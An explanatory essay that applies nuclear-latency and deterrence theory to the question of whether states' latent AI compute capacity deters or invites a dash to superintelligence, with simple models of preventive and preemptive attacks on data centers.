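# Whether latent AI compute capacity stabilizes or destabilizes deterrence

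## What latent compute capacity is and what stable deterrence means

Latent compute capacity is computing power that a country uses for ordinary purposes now but could redirect, at short notice, to an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that makes such an attempt to get there before its rivals is making a dash. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, but in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended that the US race for something short of it, artificial general intelligence (AGI), through a program like the Manhattan Project. AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as the most competent people.

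Strategists care about a dash because the winner might gain a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect analysts' ideas about how this could happen. For example, superintelligent AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or design a missile defense that stops every missile. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat such schemes. Who is right matters only partly for deterrence, because a government may act on its fear of a rival's lead even if that fear is mistaken.

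### Compute and its uses

Compute means the processing power of AI chips, the specialized processors in data centers. Developers use it mainly for training and inference. In training, they run huge quantities of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. In inference, they run the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question or write code. Most AI chips can do either job.

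*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the use of computing power equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, at the end of 2025. During that year, OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for research and training and the rest to serve around a billion users. A government in a hurry might decide that serving those users could wait, which would free about half of one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips for other work.

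Much more compute lies outside the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's operating stock at the end of 2025 was between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents, depending on how long new chips take to install. The five best-supplied developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) probably had access to less than half of it. Smaller developers, cloud customers and recommender systems such as Instagram's use part of the rest. These figures are tentative, and the leading labs' share is growing, but they suggest that the reserve a state could call on is larger than the compute its leading AI companies use.

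A commercial deal in May 2026 offers some evidence of how fast a data center can change uses. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leased all of Colossus 1, a site in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceX. According to Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, the deal covered more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and was to bring them online for Anthropic within the month. Musk said he was content to lease the site because his own AI division had already moved its training elsewhere. The chips would therefore switch from training one company's models to serving a competitor's customers. A dash would need the opposite switch, which may be harder because a site laid out for serving may lack the fast links between chips that a large training run needs. Still, the deal makes a turnaround of weeks look plausible for a single large site.

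Manufacturers build some chips only for inference. If these could not train anything, a country that owned many of them would have less latent capacity than its chip count implies. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 study, notes that engineers could probably repurpose some of today's inference chips for training without much effort. It adds that future chips would have to be deliberately bad at training before anyone could treat them as proof that no large training run was under way. A dash would probably also need a great deal of inference. Rendall and colleagues describe the prospect of AI systems that help design their successors, which then do the same work better, and running these systems would require inference.

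Whether a state can redirect this compute depends on law and politics as much as on technology. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, which have contracts with other customers too. A government would have to commandeer the machines, buy time on them, or persuade their owners, and it would then face anger from everyone whose services had stopped.

### Latency as a schedule

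The idea that a state can have the capability to make a weapon without having the weapon is much older than modern AI. In 1976, the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling asked whether India "had" the bomb, a couple of years after it had exploded a nuclear device. Schelling thought that people who asked this did not much care whether India had a finished weapon. They wanted to know whether it had the experts, laboratories and equipment to produce one if it chose. He compared this to Switzerland, which he said did not really have an army but could have one the day after it decided to.

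Latent compute is like the Swiss army in that the people and equipment already exist but do civilian work until someone decides to mobilize them.

Schelling had in mind what strategists now call nuclear latency, the ability to build nuclear weapons without having built them. Some later writers proposed that states dismantle their weapons but deliberately keep the ability to rebuild them, as a virtual nuclear arsenal that deters others from rebuilding theirs. Schelling (2009) returned to the Swiss comparison in *A world without nuclear weapons?* and argued that the question "does it have the bomb?" has to be answered with a schedule of how many weapons of what size a government could mobilize and by when. He guessed that India might need a few weeks or less by 2009, whereas the United States had needed about five years to build its first two weapons.

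A schedule for compute would similarly list how much a state could redirect and how soon. It would also need an estimate of breakout time, the interval between deciding to dash for superintelligence and achieving it. The comparison with nuclear weapons is slightly weaker here. Because people have built bombs before, engineers can estimate roughly how long one takes, but nobody can confidently do the same for superintelligence.

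### Punishment, denial and the second strike

To deter someone is to persuade them that the losses and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. *Beyond deterrence* (2023), an article on strategies of denial, uses the distinction between punishment and denial that the political scientist Glenn Snyder drew in 1961. Deterrence by punishment means threatening the aggressor with losses far greater than anything it could win, as when a nuclear power promises to destroy the cities of whoever attacks it. Deterrence by denial means threatening to make the attack fail, as when a country fortifies its border so heavily that an invasion would stall.

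A promise to match a rival's dash to superintelligence is mostly deterrence by denial. Matching the dash doesn't harm the rival, but it denies the rival a decisive advantage, which a state can't gain if its adversary reaches superintelligence at nearly the same time. A promise to wreck the rival's data centers is also deterrence by denial, though losing them would punish the rival too.

Deterrence by punishment works only if the retaliatory force can survive an attack meant to destroy it. American strategists did not see this clearly until about 1957. In his foreword to *Strategic Stability* (edited by Colby and Gerson, 2013), Schelling recalls that the Gaither Committee studied the problem that year, reached this conclusion, and found that the American force was not certain to survive. The remedy was a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. The standard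 example is Polaris missiles on submarines, which planners of the time believed no enemy could find.

The algebra shows how much work the second strike does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a game-theoretic paper on the race to AGI, compares that race with a nuclear standoff. The 2025 paper supposes that an attacker has a probability π of destroying the other side's arsenal before it can respond. If the strike works, the attacker gains a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers devastation D, and in either case it pays a fixed cost I. Waiting preserves the status quo, which the model values at about zero. Striking is then worth πV − (1 − π)D − I, and it beats waiting only if the prize exceeds the threshold

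V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With illustrative values of 100 for D and 1 for I, a first strike with a 90 percent chance of success is attractive if the prize is worth a little over 12. If the chance is 10 percent, the prize must be worth 910. As the victim's forces become safer and π falls toward zero, this threshold rises without limit, and it rises faster the more destructive the war would be.

The paper finds nothing like this in the race to AGI. Whichever side attains an AGI loyal to it dominates the other completely, so the loser cannot retaliate and waiting makes neither side safer. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that finishing second is worth roughly nothing. If the second-place state had enough compute in reserve to finish its own dash before the leader's advantage became decisive, finishing second would be worth a good deal more, and the state's latent capacity would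 provide some of the deterrence that submarines provided in the Cold War. Much of the disagreement about latent compute is about whether the trailing state could finish in time.

### Two kinds of stability and two kinds of attack

James Acton, a nuclear policy expert who wrote a chapter of the same volume, complains that strategists have never settled on one definition of "stability", and proposes two narrow ones. A crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Arms-race stability exists when neither side has a reason to enlarge or improve its nuclear force out of fear that its opponent would gain from using nuclear weapons first in a crisis.

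Early American missiles illustrate a failure of the first kind. Crews had to fuel the Atlas and Titan before launch, which could take longer than a Soviet missile's flight. In a bad enough crisis, a president might have felt obliged to fire them early rather than risk losing them. This use-it-or-lose-it pressure gave the Soviet Union a reason to fire even earlier. An arms race becomes unstable when, for example, one side builds missile defenses and the other adds warheads to get through them.

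Both ideas also apply to compute. Crisis stability would mean that neither side gains by being the first to sabotage the other's data centers, or the first to dash, when tension is high. Arms-race stability would mean that neither side feels driven to build more data centers merely because the other might use its own for a dash. Two states could have one without the other. For example, two countries with evenly matched compute might each see no advantage in moving first in a crisis, yet still spend heavily on chips every year to stay even.

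An attack motivated by fear can be preventive or preemptive. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The usual example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, years before Iraq could have had a bomb. A preemptive attack is made in the belief that the rival is about to act. Textbooks cite Israel's strike on Egypt's airfields in June 1967, though historians still argue over whether Egypt was about to attack. A state might preventively sabotage a half-built data center because of what it would allow in three years. Or it might wait until its rival seemed to be diverting chips from customers, and then strike immediately, which would be preemptive. Latent capacity could tempt a rival into either kind of attack, and the two call for different remedies. Showing that one's data centers are still doing ordinary work might calm a rival who fears that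 chips are about to be diverted, but it would do much less for a rival who fears the capacity itself.

### Three answers

Latent compute capacity could make states either more cautious toward one another or more dangerous. One view is that matched capacity deters, because neither side has much reason to start a dash if it knows the other would respond with its own and finish in time. Schelling described the nuclear version in 2009, imagining former nuclear powers that made it known they would promptly reciprocate any rearmament.

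He did not expect this to keep the peace. In the same essay he predicted that in a world of dismantled arsenals "the urge to preempt would dominate", since whoever got the first few weapons could use them to coerce the others or destroy their facilities. Applied to compute, this argument implies the opposite, that latent capacity invites attack and gives its owner, expecting one, a reason to dash before losing the chance. Rendall and colleagues think preventive war over AI is possible but far from certain, because officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and because both the United States and China have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and either country might take that risk if it could see its rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

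The third answer accepts the vulnerability and tries to use it. Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The 2025 paper proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a deterrence regime in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. On this view, vulnerable capacity keeps the peace because no state will stake everything on a project that others can ruin.

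These answers draw on two literatures that have only recently been connected. Writers on AI mostly discuss races and sabotage, and few treat latent compute as a separate subject. The detailed thinking about latency comes from nuclear strategy, and most of it was not written about AI. Schelling wrote in 2009 about abolishing nuclear weapons, and Acton wrote about the arsenals of existing nuclear powers. Applying their arguments to data centers is reasoning by analogy, and the arguments are disputed even for nuclear weapons. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, objects that the early theorists of stability relied on the view that in 1914 mobilization timetables forced Europe into a war nobody wanted. It reports that most historians now attribute that war to deliberate political choices. If they are right, the technical balance between two stocks of weapons,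 or of chips, may explain less about whether war comes than the theory of crisis stability suggests. Acton would reply that Schelling never made this balance the main cause of war, only something that could push states into war when relations were already close to breaking down.

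## The case that matched capacity deters a dash

The idea that the ability to build a weapon might deter others from building it is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In March 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a group of American officials and scientists, proposed putting the world's dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. The plants had to stand on some country's soil, and no international guard could keep that country's army out. The report therefore proposed spreading similar plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize the plants on theirs, so that "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage." Christopher Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, traces a long line of later proposals back to this one in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*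 (2010).

The best known of those proposals is in Jonathan Schell's book *The Abolition* (1984). Schell, a journalist, wanted to abolish nuclear weapons but saw that governments had no interest in founding a world government to enforce a ban. He proposed to enforce it by deterrence. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb, so any state that rearmed would soon face rivals that had rearmed too. Schell called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." The former nuclear powers would keep materials, factories and trained workers ready so that they could build a weapon in perhaps a few weeks.

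Michael Mazarr, a defense analyst now at the RAND Corporation, developed the idea in "Virtual nuclear arsenals", a 1995 article in the journal *Survival*, and in a book he edited two years later. In the book he described states taking the warheads off their missiles and storing the parts, while keeping the ability to rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Ford calls such schemes "countervailing reconstitution".

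In *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (2010), Ford distinguishes capacity that a government keeps deliberately as a hedge from capacity that it has anyway because it runs a civilian nuclear industry. Latent compute is mostly of the second kind. Companies bought the chips to serve customers, and no government chose the amount with deterrence in mind, so any match between two countries' reserves is luck and may not last.

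### How matching removes the prize

A state that secretly rearms gains an advantage only if it can do something with its weapons before its rivals have their own. A little notation, which is not Schell's, makes this easier to check. Let b be the time the cheat needs to build usable weapons, d the time before a rival notices and decides to respond, and r the time the rival then needs to build its own. The cheat has a monopoly for a period of d + r − b. If it needs a time e to exploit that monopoly, for example by forcing a surrender, the monopoly pays only when

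d + r − b > e.

Suppose the leader's dash to superintelligence takes 40 weeks, and the rival responds after 6 weeks and needs 44 more. The leader then has superintelligence to itself for 10 weeks. The leader wins if it can turn superintelligence into a decisive advantage in a month, but gains very little if that takes half a year. These numbers are invented, but they show that the rival can be slower than the leader as long as it reaches superintelligence before the leader gains a decisive advantage.

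The cheat may end up worse off than before. Schell expected a violation to bring back something like the balance of terror, with all its dangers and no monopoly to compensate for them. Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist, had similar hopes for an industrial base that could quickly switch to making weapons. He thought it would give Soviet leaders a very credible prospect of a faster arms race if they broke a treaty.

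The main advantage of the threat to match is probably its credibility, as Kahn pointed out. A president who promises to destroy an enemy's cities after losing American ones is promising something that may be pointless by then. But a government that discovers a rival building bombs will want its own, whether or not it ever promised to build them. The same should be true of a dash. A government that believed its rival was a year from superintelligence would want to hurry even if it had no doctrine of matching.

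Great powers also have few other ways to stop one another. In his 2009 essay *The Power of Abolition*, Schell imagined Russia breaking an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons and concluded that the United States could do nothing to stop it except rearm. Similarly, no court or coalition could make the United States or China give up a dash, and matching it is one of the few responses that doesn't begin with an attack.

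### The conditions

In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability* (2016), Acton asks when virtual arsenals would leave states with little incentive to rearm merely because an adversary might. He, Ford and others have given answers about warheads, and applying those answers to chips is extrapolation, except where a writer on AI is named below.

The difference between the two sides' rebuilding times must be shorter than the time the cheat needs to exploit its lead. Mazarr called unequal reaction times perhaps the most serious challenge for virtual arsenals. Such gaps can arise without anyone planning them. Ford cites a paper by Acton, Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin about plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear warheads. Russia regularly remakes its warheads, while the United States maintains the ones it has, so Russia could probably make far more pits in a year. Ford doubts that any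 treaty could equalize such rates, because they depend on secret designs, military procedures, budgets and environmental law.

The planners of 1946 wanted other countries to have plants like America's, because they thought an American monopoly would give everyone else a reason to cheat. A country that relied on matched compute would likewise have to tolerate, or even welcome, a rival with a comparable reserve of chips. Export controls work against this because they slow the weaker side's response, which makes a dash more tempting to the stronger side, and the weaker side knows it. One can still favor export controls for other reasons, but it is hard to favor them and also count on matched capacity to deter both sides.

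The capacity also has to work when its owner needs it, which is hard to ensure. The United States stopped making plutonium pits in 1989, when it closed its plant at Rocky Flats in Colorado. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, delivered its first replacement in 2003, but that pit did not pass the government's quality review until 2007. Engineers had even more trouble making Fogbank, a classified warhead material. The responsible agency had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who knew had retired or left. The engineers succeeded in 2008, but reportedly did not know at first what had fixed the problem.

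Data centers have a large advantage over virtual nuclear arsenals here because companies train and run AI models every day, which keeps their engineers in practice and exposes faults in the machines quickly. Customers also pay for latent compute, whereas a virtual nuclear arsenal would need decades of funding while it sat idle. Compute probably meets this condition more easily than any of the others.

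The capacity also has to survive an attack. In *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), George Perkovich and James Acton conclude that Schell's scheme works only if no state can destroy another's weapons complex. They point out that Schell wanted states to disperse their factories if rearmament began, but also wanted intrusive inspections beforehand, which would have revealed where the factories were. An enemy could then bomb them before they were moved. Mazarr saw the same dilemma between verification and survivability, and was not sure that anyone could resolve it.

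Existing nuclear weapons complexes look vulnerable to attack. Ford (2011), in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons?*, points out that Britain and France each concentrate theirs in a single facility, and that the United States had spent two decades consolidating its own. Rebuilding an arsenal takes a series of steps, from making the warhead to loading the submarine, and an attacker who stops any one of them stops the whole process. Compute looks less vulnerable in one respect. Most large data centers can do roughly the same work, so losing one removes some capacity but doesn't halt the rest. That advantage shrinks if a dash needs a single enormous site, or if many sites depend on the same few power lines.

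Warning matters as much as survival. Kahn worried about a hidden cache of bombs, since even a few would be decisive if nobody else had any. Ford adds that the nuclear powers have probably lost track of thousands of weapons' worth of material over the decades. Most of it is presumably stuck in old pipes or lost in the environment, but nobody can prove that. Ford also reports the argument of David Kay, a weapons inspector, that leaders often discount even good evidence of a violation because acting on it would have such serious consequences. Kay's example is the Allied inspectors who ignored German violations of the Treaty of Versailles.

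The delay d therefore includes the time a government spends hoping that it is wrong, which might be long if responding means commandeering data centers and cutting off their customers. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, is more optimistic about the warning itself. He argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice an American lead and respond, although a sudden jump might not.

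Finally, matched capacity deters a dash better if a violator needs a long time to exploit its lead. Schell thought that a world without nuclear weapons should keep defenses against them. A violator with a small, secret and untested force would then face a large and well-tested defense, and its victims would have longer to rebuild their own weapons. Ford, speaking for the US government in 2007, made the same case for missile defense. But he acknowledges that a violator's own defenses would protect it from the weapons its victims rebuilt.

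On this point, the case for matching is stronger for compute than it was for nuclear weapons. In Schell's world, the victim of a violation would have no nuclear weapons until it rebuilt them, whereas the victim of a dash might have hundreds or thousands ready to fire during the months it took to catch up. Delaney expects that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If so, e could be long, and a state that started its own dash late might still finish in time.

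This also affects how much weight to give Ford's doubts. By 2011 he had become more pessimistic about relying on virtual arsenals in a world without nuclear weapons, but he remained enthusiastic about production capacity as a supplement to existing weapons. The United States already used it this way. For example, the Obama administration planned to keep fewer spare warheads once it had modernized the plants that could make new ones. Latent compute resembles this arrangement in that the United States and China would both still have their nuclear weapons during a dash. But neither would have a superintelligence in reserve, and the comparison would fail if the first one could neutralize nuclear weapons.

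### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Two participants in the nuclear debate have since written about superintelligence. Ford wrote *Thinking about Strategy in an Artificial Superintelligence Arms Race* (2025) with Craig Wiener. In a 2026 essay for a RAND project, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr offers a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to MAIM, the regime of threatened sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

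The strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs. The United States would learn as much as it could about AI progress in China and elsewhere. It would keep investing in AI so that it never fell decisively behind. Finally, it would make its AI infrastructure more resilient by hiding and dispersing parts of it, hardening and defending the rest, and building in redundancy, and make its society more resilient through measures such as better cybersecurity, disaster recovery and protection of critical infrastructure. Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He admits that the promises would achieve little alone because the two countries trust each other too little.

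Mazarr proposes that the United States stay near the frontier all the time, not that it hold compute in reserve for a counter-dash. Staying near the frontier would serve the same purpose with less delay, since a state that is already keeping pace has little catching up to do. In his view, secure second strikes kept the Cold War peaceful, and MAIM inverts this by making the first strike itself the deterrent. He also wants an AI equivalent of the secure second strike, so that a country that used superintelligence to attack could not expect to get away with it.

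Much of this depends on how Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive. He predicts a thousand small steps, uneven across fields, with years between many discoveries and any practical advantage from them. If he is right, e is long and a modest lead is worth little. He concedes that a single dramatic threshold could change everything, and that leaders might act on a belief in such a threshold even if it were false. This is a weakness, because the promises and the steady investment would work best if progress were gradual, when a dash would be fairly unattractive anyway. If progress came in sudden leaps, deterrence would have to rest mostly on the dispersed and hardened data centers.

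Mazarr's 1990s proposal also aimed to keep states from profiting by sprinting ahead, and it also called for each side's capacity to be able to survive an attack. But it required everyone to stop by taking their weapons apart and keeping them apart, so a reassembled warhead would be clear evidence that someone had broken the rules. In the 2026 version nobody stops, so there is no equivalent of the reassembled warhead. Mazarr objects to MAIM because it offers no obvious point at which to launch an attack. A state deciding when to begin its own dash would have much the same problem, although a mistake would be less serious, since wrongly starting a dash wastes money and alarms the rival, while wrongly bombing a data center could start a war.

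The old conflict between verification and survivability also applies here. Mazarr wants the United States to be open about its intentions and to learn all it can about China's AI programs, while hiding parts of its own. If China did the same, each side would be trying to find what the other was hiding. The two aims are partly compatible, since a country could disclose what its data centers are doing but hide the power supplies and backup sites that an attacker would want to find. But a hidden data center looks much the same to a rival whether its owner built it to survive an attack or to prepare a dash.

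### Reasons to dash that a tie would not remove

The most famous criticism of virtual arsenals is Schelling's, that whoever gets ahead would attack the others before they caught up. Ford raised another, which he said in 2010 had received little attention. Weaponless deterrence seems to assume that states want nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons. If they want them for something else, a rival's ability to rebuild may not deter them. For example, a country that feared a neighbor's much larger army might prefer both countries having nuclear weapons to neither having them. By 2011 Ford suspected a "basic incoherence" in the idea, arguing that anyone who sees a need to deter rearmament has already admitted that nuclear weapons are useful for more than countering other nuclear weapons.

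That last step goes too far. A state might want the bomb to bully neighbors that have none. That purpose isn't to counter nuclear weapons, but it depends on a monopoly, which matching takes away. The Acheson-Lilienthal group had this kind of violator in mind. The objection holds only for motives that would remain after rivals matched the state's arsenal, such as prestige or fear of a larger army. Ford allows that virtual arsenals might do more good than harm even if they could not deter everyone.

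In 2009 Schell replied to a related argument, that abolition would not influence countries such as Iran and North Korea because what they feared was America's conventional strength. He agreed that conventional imbalances needed attention, but he thought a holdout would face enormous moral, economic and even military pressure if all the nuclear powers had committed themselves to abolition. This reply applies poorly to compute because it depends on a united world facing a few weak holdouts. The states most likely to dash for superintelligence are the two strongest, and either could withstand a great deal of pressure.

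Compared with nuclear weapons, AI also gives countries more reasons to dash that would still hold if a rival caught up. A bomb is useful only for threatening or killing people. Superintelligence might also cure diseases and make a country much richer, even if a rival had it too. A rival that matched a dash would deny the leader a decisive advantage but not these benefits.

Compute allows a better reply than Schell's, because a state can get these benefits without a dash. A ban on nuclear weapons would leave a country that wanted a bomb no permitted way to acquire one slowly, whereas a country that wants richer citizens and better medicine can go on developing AI at the ordinary pace. It can keep its data centers serving customers and take more care that the AI stays under human control. If its rival would match a dash anyway, dashing would bring the benefits perhaps a year or two sooner,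 but it would also bring greater danger and a crisis with another nuclear power. Most governments would probably not think that worthwhile.

The threat to match a dash might not deter a government that expected to lose at the ordinary pace. If it thought its rival's economy and armed forces would pull steadily further ahead, it would be in the position of Ford's country with the powerful neighbor. It might then prefer a world in which both sides soon had superintelligence to one in which it slowly became a second-rate power.

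## The case that latent capacity invites attack

Schell hoped that no state would rebuild its nuclear weapons if it knew its rivals would rebuild theirs. Schelling agreed that states could all rebuild, but he thought this might make a world without nuclear weapons more dangerous than a world with some. His 2009 essay, though not about AI, is still the clearest account of how the mere ability to make a weapon quickly could start a war.

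### Schelling's rebuilding race

Schelling begins by claiming that nobody can abolish the ability to build nuclear weapons. The United States had no nuclear weapons industry in 1940 and created one during a war. Every former nuclear power would therefore keep what he calls a mobilization base, meaning the people, laboratories and materials from which it could make weapons again. Inspectors could do little about this, since enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezer of Schelling's refrigerator. He believed that a responsible government would make sure it had some plutonium available for a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same.

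He then imagines a major war, or a crisis in which one looks likely. Each government expects the others to start building nuclear weapons, so each builds its own as fast as it can. Fear of coming second is enough to make a government do this, even if it doesn't want the weapons for their own sake.

The first country to build nuclear weapons has a few while its enemies have none, and its advantage may last only weeks. Schelling thought it might use the weapons to wreck its enemies' mobilization bases and demand their surrender while it built more. It might instead threaten a nuclear attack unless they let in teams to find and dismantle the bases, or even try to kill their leaders. It could sincerely call any of these self-defense, because its enemies would soon be able to do the same to it.

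Schelling expected governments to foresee all this in peacetime and therefore to keep plans for rebuilding their weapons ready for immediate use, choose targets among one another's nuclear facilities and hold practice drills. Their spies' first priority would be to learn where the enemy's mobilization bases were and how close those bases were to producing weapons. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. Without sounding very hopeful, he suggested one possible solution: once rebuilding had begun, governments could agree to let each side have a small deterrent force. The inspectors who had been checking disarmament would then check rearmament.

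The leader can also attack its rival's ability to catch up, which is an important addition to Schell's picture. In the earlier example of a dash, the leader has superintelligence to itself for 10 weeks, which is too short if it needs half a year to gain a decisive advantage. But if an attack on the rival's data centers delayed the rival by more than 16 weeks, the dash would succeed. Because the rival's reserve of compute prevents the leader from winning, the leader has a strong reason to destroy it.

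Schelling also noticed that a promise to match a rival's rearmament can be hard to tell from a plan to strike the rival. A government might say it would rearm if the other side did, but its reason for hurrying might be to get a weapon to bomb the other side's nuclear facilities.

Ford reports similar arguments from two other strategists. One of them, Kahn, valued an industrial base because it would discourage cheating, but he also saw how it could lead to war. In 1960 he wrote that if a disarmament agreement collapsed and one side got well ahead, it "might feel compelled to perform a great public service" by stopping the arms race before a balance of terror returned. The most reliable way to do so would be to eliminate its opponent. This argument is harder to dismiss because it doesn't assume that leaders are greedy or especially frightened. A government convinced that only it could be trusted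 with superintelligence might reason in the same way.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz generally thought that nuclear weapons made war less likely, but he believed that only finished weapons deter, not the factories that could build them. He expected virtual arsenals, in which countries keep the ability to build weapons but no finished ones, to bring back the temptation to move first that secure second strikes had removed. He also thought that countries would worry constantly about whether a rival could rebuild faster than they could. This worry applies to compute too, since a country that shortens its breakout time also shortens the time its rival has to notice and respond.

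Waltz also worried about the "Hamburg grab", an old Cold War scenario in which an aggressor seizes a city before its enemies have rebuilt their weapons, then keeps it because nobody wants to fight a nuclear war to get it back. This is less of a danger with compute, because the victim of a dash would have its existing armed forces, including its nuclear weapons, throughout.

### Rebuilding as a choice

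Schelling moves quickly from the claim that every government could rebuild its nuclear weapons to the claim that every government would. One reply is that a government would weigh the risks first. Rebuilding would break a treaty, frighten its neighbors and give its enemy a reason to strike, so in a minor crisis it would probably wait. An AI dash would also be expensive, since it would take chips away from paying customers and stake much of a country's technology industry on one project. A government is unlikely to order one over an incident such as a collision between two ships in the South China Sea.

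Critics of virtual arsenals often compare them to the mobilizations of 1914. As Ford describes the comparison, Germany's war plan required it to win certain objectives before Russia's huge army was ready, so once any power mobilized, a general war was almost impossible to stop. If the historians who blame deliberate political choices for that war are right, the comparison is a poor one. But Schelling's argument also allows for deliberate choice. It requires only that one government, in a sufficiently bad crisis, decide to rebuild because it thinks others may have started. The drawbacks that restrain it in a minor crisis matter less when it expects a great war anyway. The reply therefore shows that "every crisis" is an exaggeration, but it is less reassuring about the worst crises.

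Another reply is that the first state to finish reassembling its weapons would not strike. Mazarr argued in the 1990s that states were highly unlikely to adopt doctrines of launching weapons as they reassembled them. Ford countered that unless the slower side's facilities were invulnerable, the faster side would have powerful reasons to attack them, whatever its doctrine. Bruce Blair, an advocate of taking nuclear missiles off alert, thought that the first weapons to return to readiness would steady the rest of the crisis, provided that the inactive ones were safe from attack. Ford found this an astonishing concession, because if ready weapons steady a crisis, it is hard to see why anyone should dismantle them.

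History supports Mazarr more than Ford acknowledges. For several years after 1945, only the United States had usable atomic weapons, and it knew the Soviet Union would get them. Several hawks, including senior officers, wanted a preventive war. But the blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, recounts that the idea never got past a strategy exercise. Schelling himself lists later wars, from Korea to the Falklands, in which only one side had nuclear weapons. He observes that nobody used them, and credits a powerful taboo.

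This evidence is only partly reassuring. The United States could tolerate losing its nuclear monopoly, and few of the later wars threatened a nuclear power's survival. A government that expected its rival to have superintelligence in ten weeks, and thought its own survival depended on preventing this, would be under more pressure to attack than President Truman was. It could also attack data centers with malware or conventional missiles, which would not break the nuclear taboo.

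### Two kinds of fear

Schelling's story combines two mechanisms that can operate separately. One is fear of a future shift in power, which leads to preventive attack. Only one side has to be afraid. Its rival may have no aggressive plans but cannot prove that it will still have none once it is stronger. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that preventive war is particularly plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its adversaries. This fear can build over years, even when relations are calm.

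The other mechanism is reciprocal fear, which leads to preemptive attack. This can happen even when neither side wants a war and their forces are equal, but only if there is some advantage in going first, as there was with the Atlas and Titan missiles.

Latent compute probably does more to create the first kind of fear. A missile crew that expects an attack can launch within minutes, before the missile is hit. A dash may take months, during which the data centers stay where they are. A government that began a dash because it feared an attack would therefore give its rival a better reason to attack and plenty of time to do it. Use-it-or-lose-it pressure would be strong only if the government could hide the dash or finish it before the attack came.

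Attacking the rival's data centers first would not help much either. Unlike a first strike on missiles, it would leave the rival with most of its missiles and bombers, which could destroy the attacker's data centers in return. This could change if armed forces came to depend heavily on AI running in those data centers. Striking them first might then weaken the rival's ability to respond, and reciprocal fear of attack would be much more dangerous.

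### When fear leads to attack

A simple model shows how these fears could lead to an attack. Suppose a state thinks there is a probability p that its rival is dashing, and would lose L if the dash succeeded. An attack would cost C and has a probability s of stopping the dash. To keep things simple, assume that any dash succeeds unless an attack stops it. If the state waits, its expected loss is pL. If it attacks, its expected loss is C + p(1 − s)L. Attacking is better when

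p × s × L > C.

Suppose L is 100, s is 0.5 and C is 20. The state then attacks once p exceeds 0.4, so it may attack even if it thinks its rival is probably not dashing. If s is only 0.2, the state never attacks, because even when it is certain of the dash, an attack averts a loss of only 20, which is no more than C. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that making data centers hard to destroy is a more robust remedy than reassurance, because reassurance has to keep p from exceeding 0.4 in every crisis, while a low enough s removes the reason to attack whatever p is.

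Each side's suspicion can also raise the other's, even when neither learns anything new about what the other is doing. Suppose that each side's own evidence, perhaps from satellites and intercepted messages, puts the probability of a dash by the other at 0.25, which is too low for either to attack. But each knows that a government that suspects a dash may start its own to keep up. Each therefore takes its initial 0.25 and adds half of what it believes the other's estimate to be, which raises both estimates to 0.375. When each side realizes that the other has become more suspicious, it adds half of 0.375 to its initial 0.25 instead and reaches about 0.44, which is above the threshold for attack. If nothing interrupts this process, both estimates approach 0.5.

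More generally, if both sides start from p₀ and add a fraction k of the other's estimate, they settle at

p = p₀ / (1 − k).

If the estimates start at 0.25, they pass 0.4 when k is greater than 0.375. This is a problem for the view that matched capacity deters, because k is large when each side is expected to match a dash quickly. A reliable threat to match makes a deliberate dash less attractive, but it also makes a false alarm spread faster.

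The fear of being attacked lowers the threshold further. If a state thinks war will come with probability w even if it waits, waiting avoids only part of the expected cost of war, so the additional cost of attacking is only (1 − w)C. If w is 0.5, this additional cost falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold falls from 0.4 to 0.2. The state with a 0.2 chance of success, which previously would never have attacked, now attacks once p exceeds 0.5.

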